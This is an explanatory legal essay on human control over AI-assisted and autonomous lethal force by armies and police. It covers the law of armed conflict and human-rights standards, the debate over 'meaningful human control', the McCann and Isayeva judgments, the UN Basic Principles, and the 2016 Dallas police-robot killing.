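# Legal rules for human supervision of AI-enabled lethal force by armies and police

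## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and which law governs a killing

Armies use artificial intelligence to find targets, and some police forces own robots that can carry a weapon. The rules meant to keep a person in charge of the killing are spread across treaties on the conduct of war, human rights treaties, national statutes, defence ministry directives and police manuals, and no single code brings them together. They differ on who must decide to use force, when, with what information, and what happens if someone skips the procedure.

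Before applying any of these rules, a lawyer has to settle what kind of machine fired and whether the law of war or the stricter law that binds police governs the shot. Neither answer determines the other. The weapon's autonomy also doesn't determine whether a killing is lawful, because an army can use a fully autonomous weapon lawfully and a person who pulls the trigger can commit murder.

An imaginary weapon can illustrate both questions. It is a machine gun on a fixed mount, with a heat and motion sensor and a small computer. An engineer has stored a description of how a person appears to the sensor: warm, upright, of a certain size, and moving at walking or running pace. The gun fires whenever something in its arc fits that description. An army could mount it in a front-line trench, a border agency on a fence, or a prison service on a wall.

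### Three kinds of system

A gun is a remotely operated weapon if a guard in a bunker watches a video feed, aims with a joystick and fires, and the computer has no connection to the trigger. Legally, it differs little from a rifle in the guard's hands. Britain's Reaper drones are also remotely operated. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, quotes government figures showing that the drones had fired 293 missiles and dropped 52 laser-guided bombs by the autumn of 2012. Each one required a command from the flight crew.

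If the computer analyzes the video and draws a red box around anyone it rates as a probable intruder, but the guard still controls the trigger, the software is a decision-support system. Such software need not be connected to a weapon. An army can use it to compile a list of people or buildings for the pilots of ordinary aircraft to attack. A person still approves each attack but may know little about the target beyond what the screen shows, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it.

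A gun becomes an autonomous weapon when a computer selects its targets and fires it. Many states share the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies the term to any weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or sound, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The person who activates it does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

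This definition does not require AI. Landmines meet it, and so do ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. An aircraft that navigates by itself but waits for an order to fire does not meet it.

A person can intervene at three moments, and the systems differ in which of them remain open.

| | Setting limits beforehand | Approving the strike | Watching and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated weapon | Yes, through orders and rules of engagement | Yes: a person aims and fires | Yes: the same person is watching and can hold fire |
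| Decision-support system | Yes: someone chooses the data and the criteria | Yes: a person accepts or rejects each proposal | Yes, if anyone checks again between approval and attack |
| Autonomous weapon | Yes: type of target, area, duration, number of strikes | No: the sensor reading triggers the strike | Only if the designers provided for it and there is time to react |

The kinds of weapon in the table differ less than their separate rows suggest. A 2011 British doctrine note, which Article 36 criticised, described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The Ministry of Defence wrote that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. On the imaginary gun, that step might be a menu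 setting, so an inspector could not classify the weapon from its hardware alone and would have to find out which mode it was in.

So far armies have mostly used the autonomous mode against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present. According to the ICRC, an operator who can intervene supervises almost all such weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC sees these limits weakening elsewhere, as militaries build AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

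States have struggled to agree on a definition. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a dispute at UN talks in Geneva over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" its target as well as select and engage it. Some delegations took the word to mean recognising that something in front of the sensor fits a profile, while others took it to mean working out the profile itself. The second reading would exclude the imaginary gun, because an engineer wrote its profile, and would exclude many real weapons for the same reason. The first reading is more useful, and the UN text of September 2026 had to address the point. States also disagree about the word "lethal", which the United States, Russia, China and others want to keep in the name. Their opponents answer that the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality.

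### Two standards for killing

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, rests on the assumption that armies will kill each other's soldiers. A combatant is a lawful target because of his status, even when he is asleep or walking away from the fighting. The attacker does not have to show that the combatant was about to hurt anyone, but has three duties that limit the attack.

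Distinction means that soldiers may direct attacks only at military objects, combatants, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Nobody may attack a fighter who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because he has surrendered or is wounded or sick. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians and civilian property to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The life of the combatant under attack does not count in this assessment.

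Precautions are the steps planners and commanders must take to limit civilian harm. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods with civilians in mind, warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, taking military considerations into account.

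Human rights law was conceived to protect individuals from their own state, and it permits killing in far fewer circumstances than the law of armed conflict does. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), a report on a meeting of 22 practitioners and academics convened by the ICRC, compares the two standards. Under the law-enforcement standard, an officer may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, when milder means have failed or hold no promise of working. The person targeted must individually pose an imminent threat to life or limb, so belonging to a dangerous group is not enough.

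The vocabulary overlaps with IHL's, which causes confusion. A police officer judging proportionality must also weigh the suspect's life. The duty to take precautions, which the European Court of Human Rights developed in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), aims to avoid using force at all. The state must also give officers less lethal equipment where circumstances call for it and investigate alleged unlawful killings.

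### Which standard applies

Whether a soldier or a police officer did the killing does not by itself determine which law applies. Some of Gaggioli's experts proposed applying international humanitarian law (IHL) to soldiers and the law-enforcement standard to police, but most rejected the idea because police sometimes fight in wars and soldiers sometimes keep order.

Which law governs a killing depends first on the situation. Outside armed conflict, IHL does not apply, so the law-enforcement standard governs every shot, whoever fires it. During an armed conflict, IHL covers only force linked to the conflict, so a soldier who shoots a looter for looting cannot rely on it. When the force is linked to the conflict, the governing law depends on the target. The attacker may apply IHL to an enemy fighter or a civilian directly taking part in hostilities, but the law-enforcement standard still governs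 force against any other civilian.

The right to life continues to apply during war. The ICRC holds that human rights law applies in both peace and armed conflict, and most human rights treaties do not let a state suspend the right to life in an emergency. The European Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war, but no European state had invoked it when Gaggioli wrote. In 1996 the International Court of Justice rejected some governments' argument that the main UN treaty on civil rights protected life only in peacetime. It held that the right also applies during hostilities, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. A soldier who kills an enemy combatant in accordance with that law therefore does not violate the combatant's right to life, while one who summarily shoots a prisoner violates both bodies of law. The United States and Israel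 have denied that their human rights treaties bind them outside their own territory.

Informed people can apply these steps and reach different conclusions. Gaggioli's experts considered a rebel fighter asleep at home with his family in government-controlled territory. IHL permits the army to kill him, and most of the experts thought the law-enforcement standard irrelevant to force against fighters. The UN Human Rights Committee had taken the opposite view in 1982, after Colombian police lay in wait for suspected guerrillas at a house in Bogotá and killed them. It found a violation of the right to life, partly because the police gave them no warning or chance to surrender.

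### The same gun in three places

On the front line, the gun's operator works under IHL. The ICRC treats each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and engages someone as a separate attack, and considers each attack to begin when the weapon is activated, because no human judgement enters afterwards. So before switching the gun on, the operator must satisfy himself that any burst it might fire will be lawful, whoever sets it off, anywhere in its arc and for as long as it is live.

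The commander needs to know whether farmers, medics or people fleeing the other side will cross the arc, who is behind the target and within range of the bullets, how the sensor performs at night or in rain, and what happens if the enemy tries to fool it. A careful commander might be able to answer all of these questions for an hour, over a stretch of empty ground that the army has watched for weeks.

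Surrender is the harder problem, since it can change a soldier's status within seconds of the weapon's activation. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down his rifle and one about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor that registers only shapes. A wounded man may crawl towards the gun to get help. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as an offer to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to ban them. No treaty currently bans autonomous guns that fire at soldiers, although the 1997 convention forbids its parties to lay mines that are set off by a soldier's footstep.

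A supervisor with a stop button helps attackers comply with IHL, which obliges them to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But his presence also undermines the case for the automatic mode, because if he is watching anyway and has time to judge, it is not obvious why he should not fire the weapon himself. On the ICRC's reading, the duty of precaution may sometimes require an army to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike.

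If the gun instead guards a fence between two countries at peace, the commander's reconnaissance is of no use, because nobody who approaches the fence is a lawful target by status. The border agency must know, about this individual at this moment, that he is about to kill or seriously injure someone and that a shout, a warning shot or an arrest would not stop him. Detecting a person's body heat at the fence establishes neither. Better planning cannot solve this, since the facts that could justify the shot do not yet exist when the operator turns the gun on. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the use of such weapons in law enforcement "likely" incompatible with human rights law, which seems too cautious for a gun that fires at anyone it detects.

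East Germany installed such guns along its border, together with anti-personnel mines, after about two and a half million people fled the country between 1949 and 1961. People who tried to cross died after triggering these devices, as the European Court of Human Rights (2001) recounted in a case brought by Egon Krenz and two other former senior officials. The three, whom German courts had convicted over deaths at the border, argued that their acts had not been crimes under East German or international law at the time. The Court said that a state practice that so flagrantly infringed the right to life could not protect them.

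If the two countries are at war, the fence case is harder to judge. Soldiers may lawfully shoot an enemy scout but not a refugee, and the figure in the dark could be either. Gaggioli's experts discussed a similar case, in which a car speeds towards a military checkpoint and ignores orders to stop. They broadly agreed that soldiers in doubt must escalate force gradually, trying non-lethal means first where they can, but disagreed about whether that duty comes from IHL or from human rights law. A gun that fires on detection doesn't give the guards the time or contact with the person that they need to resolve the doubt.

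The rules for firing on someone escaping from a prison depend largely on who is held there. For prisoners of war, Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention makes the use of weapons against an escaping prisoner an extreme measure, which warnings must always precede. The ICRC's 1960 commentary, which Gaggioli quotes, accepted that a camp might mark a line that prisoners cross at the risk of being shot, but added that even then fire "may not be opened automatically". "Automatically" here presumably meant "as a matter of course" and did not refer to sensors, but the reason given also applies to a gun triggered by sensors: the prisoner must have one last chance to turn back, after a warning that he clearly perceives and understands. The commentary allows a whistle or a bell, so a siren on the gun might serve as the warning. Someone would still have to know that the prisoner had heard the siren,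 understood it and kept going.

Ordinary convicts come under the law-enforcement standard. The European Convention allows force to prevent a lawfully held person from escaping, but only if it is absolutely necessary. Gaggioli's background paper takes the view that shooting an escaper who threatens nobody is disproportionate, even if no other means would stop him.

In Gaggioli's prison case, detained fighters riot and some try to escape while armed comrades attack from outside to free them. The experts agreed that IHL governs force against the attackers, but that the guards must still warn the escapers and use graduated force against them. An attacker and an escaper could be a metre apart on the same wall and look identical to a heat sensor, so a guard would have to know which of them had come from inside to apply the right law to each.

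### Meaningful human control

The gun had a human operator in all three places, but that alone did not settle any of the legal questions. The campaign group Article 36 made this complaint about British policy in April 2013. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but the doctrine note did not rule out attacks that no human had authorised. Because somebody sets up every weapon, the promise could be read so loosely that it was impossible to break. The group asked for a legal duty to keep each individual attack under "meaningful human control", and the phrase caught on. Later that year Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

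A British minister gave the loosest account of control, the one Article 36 was attacking, in a Commons debate in June 2013 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). The minister said that some defensive systems can run in automatic mode, but that a person always sets the parameters. By that test, the gun on the border fence is under control once someone has set its arc of fire and operating hours.

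Article 36's version has three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. The guard who fires at every red box on his screen would fail this test because he lacks adequate information, although no autonomous weapon is involved. A ship's crew might pass if it understands its missile-defence gun and runs it for ten minutes over empty sea.

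Much then depends on what counts as one "attack". If the gun stays on for a week and fires on five nights, has the operator launched one attack or five? The ICRC would say five, but it concedes that states and scholars disagree. Article 36 says that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. A government that counted the week as one attack could accept this principle and still leave the gun on.

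*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under this definition the ship's gun may not qualify, whereas the ICRC counts it as autonomous and asks whether its use is lawful. The drawback is that one cannot say which weapons the ban would cover without first defining meaningful human control.

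The ICRC proposes to maintain control through limits on what kinds of object the weapon may strike, for how long, over what area, how many times, and whether civilians may be present. An investigator could check afterwards whether these limits were followed. The ICRC also proposes effective supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. It still uses the phrase itself, which appears in the full title of its statement of 18 November 2026, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

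Governments have tended to use more flexible wording. Britain adopted "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the admission that a limit exists but criticised the lack of detail. The UN drafts of 2025 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a standard whose requirements vary with the weapon and the setting. In September 2025, delegations were still debating what the phrase meant.

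One objection to all these formulas is that they are too vague to be law. An officer cannot tell from the word "meaningful" whether thirty seconds with a target file is enough, so he cannot know in advance whether he is complying, and a state can accept the formula without changing what it does. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found that people were already using the phrase variously to mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. Before the 2017 talks, the British government considered working definitions of "human control" and of the weapons themselves "an essential first step", according to Article 36's *UK government*.

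The usual reply is that the law of war already relies on terms like these. Article 36 observed that there is no way to state where the tipping point lies between civilian harm and military advantage. States and scholars disagree even about what counts as harm and what counts as advantage. Commanders still apply the proportionality rule, and its meaning develops as people act on it, argue about it and respond to what others have done.

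This is a fair answer about "meaningful", since "excessive" is no more exact, but it works less well for "human control". Under the proportionality rule, a commander at least knows what to compare with what, and when, while states have yet to agree on what the human is supposed to control. Practice also has to be visible before anyone can learn from it, and Article 36 noted in the same paper that Britain keeps both its weapons reviews and its rules of engagement secret. Practice could well settle on a weak standard, too. If enough armies treat a click on a proposed target as control, and other states do not object, the phrase will come to mean roughly that.

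## The duty to plan operations to protect life: McCann v United Kingdom

On 6 March 1988 four British soldiers in plain clothes shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican armed group, in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed that the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this and had not themselves breached the right to life. It still found that Britain had violated that right because of the way officials had planned and controlled the operation.

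McCann involved no software, but a police officer who acts on a computer's assessment of a suspect is in much the same position as the soldiers in that case, who had to rely on what other people told them and had no time to check it.

### What the soldiers believed

By early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the IRA was planning an attack in Gibraltar, a British territory bordering Spain. They expected a car bomb at the changing of the guard on Tuesday 8 March. The local police commissioner was in charge, and soldiers of the Special Air Service (SAS), an army special forces unit, were there to help with arrests. The commissioner's order listed protecting life and arresting the offenders among its aims. Under their written rules, the soldiers could open fire only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was about to endanger life and there was no other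 way to prevent it.

At a midnight briefing before the operation, intelligence officers said that the suspects would drive the bomb in, would almost certainly be armed, and would probably use a radio detonator. Police officers there also remembered hearing about a timer, but the soldiers remembered only a "button job", a bomb that someone could set off by pressing a button.

On Sunday 6 March a man parked a white Renault where the guard assembled. More than an hour passed before the watchers identified him as Sean Savage, whom the briefing had described as an expert bomb-maker. Daniel McCann and Mairead Farrell then crossed the border on foot, and at about 14.50 all three stood looking at the car. The police considered an arrest. The deputy commissioner asked whether anyone had positively identified the suspects, and the answer was "80% identification". The three then walked away, which suggested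 they might only be on reconnaissance, and the police held back.

Once the police were sure who the suspects were, a bomb-disposal adviser known in the judgment as Soldier G looked at the Renault from the outside for less than two minutes. He noticed a rusty aerial on a fairly new car and reported a "suspect car bomb". The Court later took this to mean little more than that he could not rule out a bomb. The commissioner understood G to mean a "possible car bomb". Soldier E, who commanded the SAS team, said that G had confirmed their suspicion. Soldier D said E had told him there was a bomb in the car, and Soldier A was 100 per cent sure there was one.

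At 15.40 the commissioner signed a form handing control to the soldiers. A few minutes later two of them caught up with McCann and Farrell outside a petrol station. By coincidence a police car sounded its siren nearby. McCann's hand moved across his body and Farrell reached for her handbag, and the soldiers fired. Savage, a short distance away, spun round at the noise and moved his hand towards his pocket, and the other two soldiers shot him. Five bullets hit McCann, eight hit Farrell and sixteen hit Savage.

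| What the soldiers believed | What it rested on | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| The Renault contained a bomb | The aerial, and Savage "fiddling" with something before he got out | No bomb |
| Any of the three could set it off with one button | A radio-controlled device found in Brussels six weeks before, and other experience of the IRA | No transmitter on any of them |
| The three were probably armed | Intelligence and their past convictions | No weapons |

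The authorities had been right about the plot itself. Keys in Farrell's handbag led police to another car in Marbella, Spain, containing 64 kilograms of explosive and two timers.

### Why the soldiers' mistake was not a violation

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes, such as defending people from unlawful violence. The Court found no convincing evidence for the families' claim that the British authorities had planned the killings. It then examined the soldiers' decision to fire separately from the operation that led up to it.

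The Court held that force can be justified if it rests on an honest belief that the person has good reasons to hold at the time, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. Any other rule would put an unrealistic burden on officers and perhaps endanger their lives or other people's. The soldiers had good reasons for their belief because their superiors had told them about a bomb and a button that could detonate it. The Court also had to look beyond the soldiers' state of mind, because otherwise the shooting could have been justified whatever errors officials had passed on, provided that the soldiers sincerely believed them.

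The authorities therefore also had to plan and run the operation in a way that made it as unlikely as possible that anyone would need to use lethal force. The Court held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had failed to do so. *Northern Ireland* (1995), an article by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, called the judgment the Court's first attempt to define when a state may use potentially lethal force to defend people from violence.

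### What the planners got wrong

The authorities could have tried to arrest the suspects at the border. They had photographs, real names and aliases, and a surveillance team and an arrest group were close by. They let the three in because they wanted all of them present and enough evidence to convict them. The Court said that if officials expected a bomb, the danger to the town outweighed the risk of a failed prosecution. The nine dissenting judges thought that the police might have had to release the suspects, who could then have tried again. That concern was real, and the majority treated the decision to let the suspects in as only one relevant factor. The duty is to consider an arrest while it can still be made safely, before an officer has to interpret a hand movement from three metres away.

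Planners must also allow for the possibility that their intelligence is wrong. Since nobody expected the attack before Tuesday, the Court thought it equally possible that the suspects had come on Sunday to look around. Calling the bomb a "button job" was also too simple. An engineer told the Gibraltar inquest that such a transmitter normally had three switches. Someone could leave two on, but would risk flat batteries or an accidental explosion. The officials had presented "a series of working hypotheses" to the soldiers as certainties, which in the Court's view made lethal force "almost unavoidable".

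The dissenters replied that the soldiers would have done the same if they had known the bomb was only suspected, because the risk to the town was grave either way. That may be true of the moment they fired. The doubt would have been more useful earlier, when the commanders were choosing where to make the arrest, how close to get and whether to clear people away from the car. They had an evacuation plan but did not mean to use it until Monday or Tuesday.

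The method of arrest gave the suspects little chance to surrender. The soldiers had rehearsed drawing their pistols at close range, shouting a warning and making the suspects lie down. Soldier A could not say afterwards whether his warning had come out. At that distance, someone startled by a siren may move in much the same way as someone reaching for a detonator. The dissenters defended the planning by pointing out that without the siren the soldiers might well have arrested all three without firing, but a plan that could fail because a suspect was startled had a very small margin for error.

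Finally, the Court criticised the soldiers' training. All four shot to kill and kept firing until their target could no longer press a button. The majority compared this unfavourably with the guide for Gibraltar's police, which left the final decision to fire to the individual officer alone, based on conditions at that moment. The dissenters objected that a wounded bomber can still press a button, which seems right if there is a bomb. But the majority was also concerned with how the failures combined. If soldiers are trained to shoot until the suspect is dead, the people briefing them must take the greatest care over what they say, because no later step will correct a mistake.

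The Court ordered Britain to pay £38,700 in legal costs but awarded the families no damages, because the three people killed had been planning to plant a bomb. It did not rule on anyone's criminal guilt, so a state that plans badly may lose in court years later without any of its planners being punished.

### Heavy bombs in a village

A decade later, in *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights applied the planning duty to an air attack. A large group of Chechen fighters had entered Katyr-Yurt, a Chechen village where between 18,000 and 25,000 people were living, and the Russian army attacked it with artillery and aircraft. The applicant, Zara Isayeva, was fleeing the village with her family on 4 February 2000 when a Russian aircraft dropped a bomb near their minibus, killing her son and three nieces, the youngest of whom was six. Russian investigators counted 46 dead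 civilians, and the Court thought the true number might be significantly higher.

The Court accepted that the fighters' presence might have justified lethal force, including aircraft and artillery. It also found that the fighters' arrival could hardly have surprised the commanders, who had discussed using aircraft the evening before. But there was no sign that anyone had seriously worked out how to warn the residents, how long they would need to leave, which roads they would use, or who would help the infirm. The general in command called in jets without specifying what they should carry. The jets arrived "apparently by default" with unguided bombs that had a damage radius of more than a kilometre.

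The army announced a safe way out, but the residents heard of it only after hours of bombing. The pilots did not mention a corridor in their evidence. Soldiers at the roadblock must have seen people leaving, but nobody seems to have alerted the pilots. Unlike the soldiers in Gibraltar, who were given information that was stated too definitely, the pilots at Katyr-Yurt apparently never received information that could have saved lives.

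The Court judged the fighting in Chechnya "against a normal legal background", because Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency and had not suspended any of its obligations under the Convention. Many lawyers would instead describe the fighting as an armed conflict and begin with the law of war. The Court held that using such bombs in a populated area, outside wartime and without first evacuating civilians, was incompatible with the caution expected of a law-enforcement body. It also required the state to take all feasible precautions in choosing its means and methods, which is close to the wording of the law of war. So a government that calls its campaign a police operation cannot rely on the wider permission to kill that applies in war.

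### The duty to investigate

In *McCann*, the Court held that the right to life requires an effective official investigation whenever agents of the state kill someone, because a ban on arbitrary killing would achieve little if nobody had to examine the deaths afterwards. Britain had met this requirement. The Gibraltar inquest sat for nineteen days and heard 79 witnesses, and the families' lawyers could question the people who had planned the operation. The jury found the killings lawful by nine votes to two. An investigation can therefore be adequate even if the Court later disagrees with its result.

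*Isayeva* sets out what an effective investigation involves. The authorities must start it without waiting for relatives to complain. The investigators must be independent of the people involved, work promptly and secure the evidence. They must be able to establish whether the force was justified and who was responsible. The investigation must be open to some public scrutiny, and the next of kin must be able to take part. Russia opened its criminal investigation at least seven months after the attack, never identified who was responsible for the safe corridor, and closed the case without charging anyone. The European Court of Human Rights found a separate violation for this. In *Abuyeva and Others v. Russia* (2010), brought by other victims of the same attack, it criticised Russia for still not having investigated effectively.

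Anyone investigating an AI-assisted killing would also need the images the system used, its software version and settings, and the messages that staff sent to the officer. Police who let the system overwrite these records could be in breach even if the shot was lawful.

### The global rules

The European Convention binds only European states. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) are addressed to police everywhere, and to soldiers when they exercise police powers. They are not a treaty, but many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding, according to *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, a briefing from the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for humanitarian and human rights law.

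Under Principle 9, the law-enforcement standard, officers may use firearms only as a last resort to defend themselves or others, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger or stop them escaping. Deliberately lethal fire has a stricter limit and must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to obey it. They may leave out the warning if it would put them at undue risk, endanger others, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless in the circumstances.

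Under the Principles, superiors are also responsible if they knew or should have known of unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop it. An officer who complies with the Principles by refusing an order to use force must not be punished.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil rights, protects life in most of the world's countries. The Human Rights Committee, which supervises the treaty, explains this protection in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. The comment includes a planning duty like the one in *McCann*.

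Under paragraph 65 of the comment, states must consider the effect on the right to life whenever they develop, buy, sell or use a weapon. The Committee considers that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions, including who is legally responsible for what they do. States should not develop or use such weapons, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life and the rest of international law. A government must therefore show that a weapon is lawful before deploying it, though this is not an outright ban. General comments carry considerable authority but do not bind states in the way the treaty does.

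Paragraph 14 covers less-lethal weapons such as Tasers and rubber bullets. States should have them independently tested and monitor their effect on life, and only officers with appropriate training may use them. A robot armed with a Taser instead of a gun therefore still needs a trained person to judge whether force is necessary.

### "Armed, 92% confidence"

Suppose a police force connects the cameras in a railway station to software that scans for guns. The software draws a box around a man on a platform and labels him "armed, 92% confidence". Armed officers are two minutes away.

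The figure might mean that when the software gives this label in conditions like these, it is right 92 times out of 100, so eight of every hundred people it labels are carrying something else. It might instead be an internal score that nobody has compared with real results, in which case the officers could learn very little from it.

Or it might be the share of armed people whom the software detects. Suppose it flags 92 per cent of people with guns and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else, and that one traveller in 10,000 is armed. Among a million travellers, 100 would have guns, and the software would flag 92 of them. It would also flag about 9,999 of the 999,900 people without guns, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags would have a gun.

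Even if the label were certain to be correct, it would settle only part of the legal question. A man with a gun in his bag may not be about to use it, and he may be a plain-clothes officer. A warning or an arrest might also still stop him.

Under the reasoning in *McCann*, the control room should pass on its doubts along with the alarm. It might tell the officers that software has detected a possible gun in the man's right hand, that the image is forty seconds old and partly obscured, that nobody has confirmed the detection, and that the man has threatened no one. It should also send them the image. If the software often mistakes umbrellas for rifles in poor light, the officers should learn this in training, because they won't have time to study error rates on the way to the platform.

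The dispatcher would repeat the Gibraltar error by shortening all this to "armed man on platform four". The error could also recur less obviously if a second program gave the same result as the first and a supervisor took this as confirmation, although both relied on the same image. In Gibraltar, "80% identification" reached the deputy commissioner as a percentage, and the police waited. The bomb report carried no number, and it had become a certainty by the time it reached the soldiers. A percentage on the screen helps only if the radio message includes it and the people who receive it understand what it measures.

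The commander still has to plan for the eight cases in a hundred where even a well-tested label is wrong. Officers could move travellers away, approach from behind cover and tell the man to keep his hands visible. If they have been trained to treat any sudden movement by a person labelled "armed" as an attack, the label has in effect largely determined whether they shoot. An officer who shoots a man holding a phone may have honestly believed, with good reason, that he was a threat. The officer may then not have violated the man's right to life by firing, but the state may have done so through the way it set up the system and briefed the officer. American constitutional law puts more weight on whether the officer acted reasonably.

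### Can an autonomous weapon meet the police standard?

In the station, a person still decides whether to shoot. In a 2014 report, Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who had called for meaningful control over weapons, also raised the problem of autonomous weapons in policing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) expects police as well as armies to use them. The group's summary, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), concludes that such weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy.

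The argument from the right to life has two versions. The first is that machines lack the abilities needed to use force lawfully. A machine would have to recognise an imminent threat, tell whether someone had understood a warning, notice surrender and know whether milder means would work. These are hard judgements, and people often get them wrong too. This objection also becomes weaker as software improves, and AI has been improving quickly.

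The other version is about who decides to use force and when, so better sensors do not answer it. The Basic Principles give the decision to a law enforcement official, meaning an officer of the law, and a machine is not one. A government could answer that the official is whoever switches the weapon on. But that official, like the border agency with its gun on the fence, does not yet have the facts that could justify a shot, and no official makes a decision when those facts appear.

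Human Rights Watch (2025) also objects that such weapons violate human dignity because they kill without understanding the value of a life and reduce people to data points. It adds that developers' biases could affect whom the weapons select as targets. Testing might reveal and reduce bias, but the dignity objection would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake. That objection is open to dispute, since someone facing a frightened officer might well prefer a more accurate machine.

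One reply to the case against these weapons is that a machine has no life to defend and can wait. Officers sometimes shoot because they fear that hesitating will get them killed. A robot can let a suspect draw, or even fire at it, before anyone concludes that he is dangerous. Principles 9 and 10 partly support this argument. Self-defence cannot justify force by a machine, because Principle 9 protects people, not equipment. Principle 10's exception for warnings that would endanger the officer also does not apply if no officer is nearby. A robot should therefore have to meet a stricter standard than a person in the same place, and might sometimes be able to meet it more easily.

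A robot's ability to wait is a reason to send it, but not to let it decide to shoot. An unarmed robot with a camera and a loudspeaker can wait just as long, and so can an officer operating a remotely controlled weapon from a safe place. That officer cannot claim self-defence either, though he may know less about the scene than someone who is there.

The reply is also weakest when somebody else's life is in danger, because the pressure to shoot is greatest then. The soldiers in Gibraltar fired mainly to stop what they took to be a bomb threatening the town. A robot in their place could have waited without risk to itself, but it would have had the same false report about the car and therefore the same reason to fire at once.

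That leaves emergencies in which a human operator would be too slow. Suppose a gunman is killing people in a corridor. A commander has seen him, ruled out other means and identified him to a weapon that can fire only at him, only in that corridor and only for the next few seconds. The weapon may choose the exact moment to fire, but a person has already assessed the gunman and the threat he poses. There seems to be no reason why the law-enforcement standard must forbid this in every case, so the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply is probably slightly too strong. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prohibit even this use. Under existing law the exception is very narrow, and the commander would still have to stop the weapon if the gunman dropped his gun and raised his hands.

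## Armed police robots in the United States: Dallas, San Francisco and the state bills

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army veteran, opened fire on police officers at a protest march in Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. Police cornered him in a college building and killed him early the next morning with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. When San Francisco debated armed robots in 2022, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, called Dallas the country's "first and only robot use of deadly force".

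The robot was an improvised, remotely operated weapon with no autonomy. An officer steered it from a distance, and a person set off the charge after police had been talking to Johnson for about two hours. The case still matters because the officer at the controls was out of Johnson's reach and did not have to decide in seconds. American law gives police wide latitude to kill, largely because officers often face a threat at close range and have to decide that quickly.

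### The decision in Dallas

Johnson had taken cover on the second floor of El Centro College, where officers could reach him only by advancing into his line of fire. Police Chief David Brown said that during the negotiations Johnson laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had killed and said he wanted to kill more. Johnson also claimed to have planted bombs downtown, but police searched and found none.

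Brown asked his tactical team for a plan that would not send officers down the corridor. In fifteen or twenty minutes, they proposed putting about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, on the robot's arm, driving the robot up to a wall near Johnson and detonating the charge. Brown approved the plan. By his own account, the only guidance he gave about the charge was not to bring the building down. The mayor, Mike Rawlings, said afterwards that police had given Johnson the choice of coming out safely or staying where he was and facing force.

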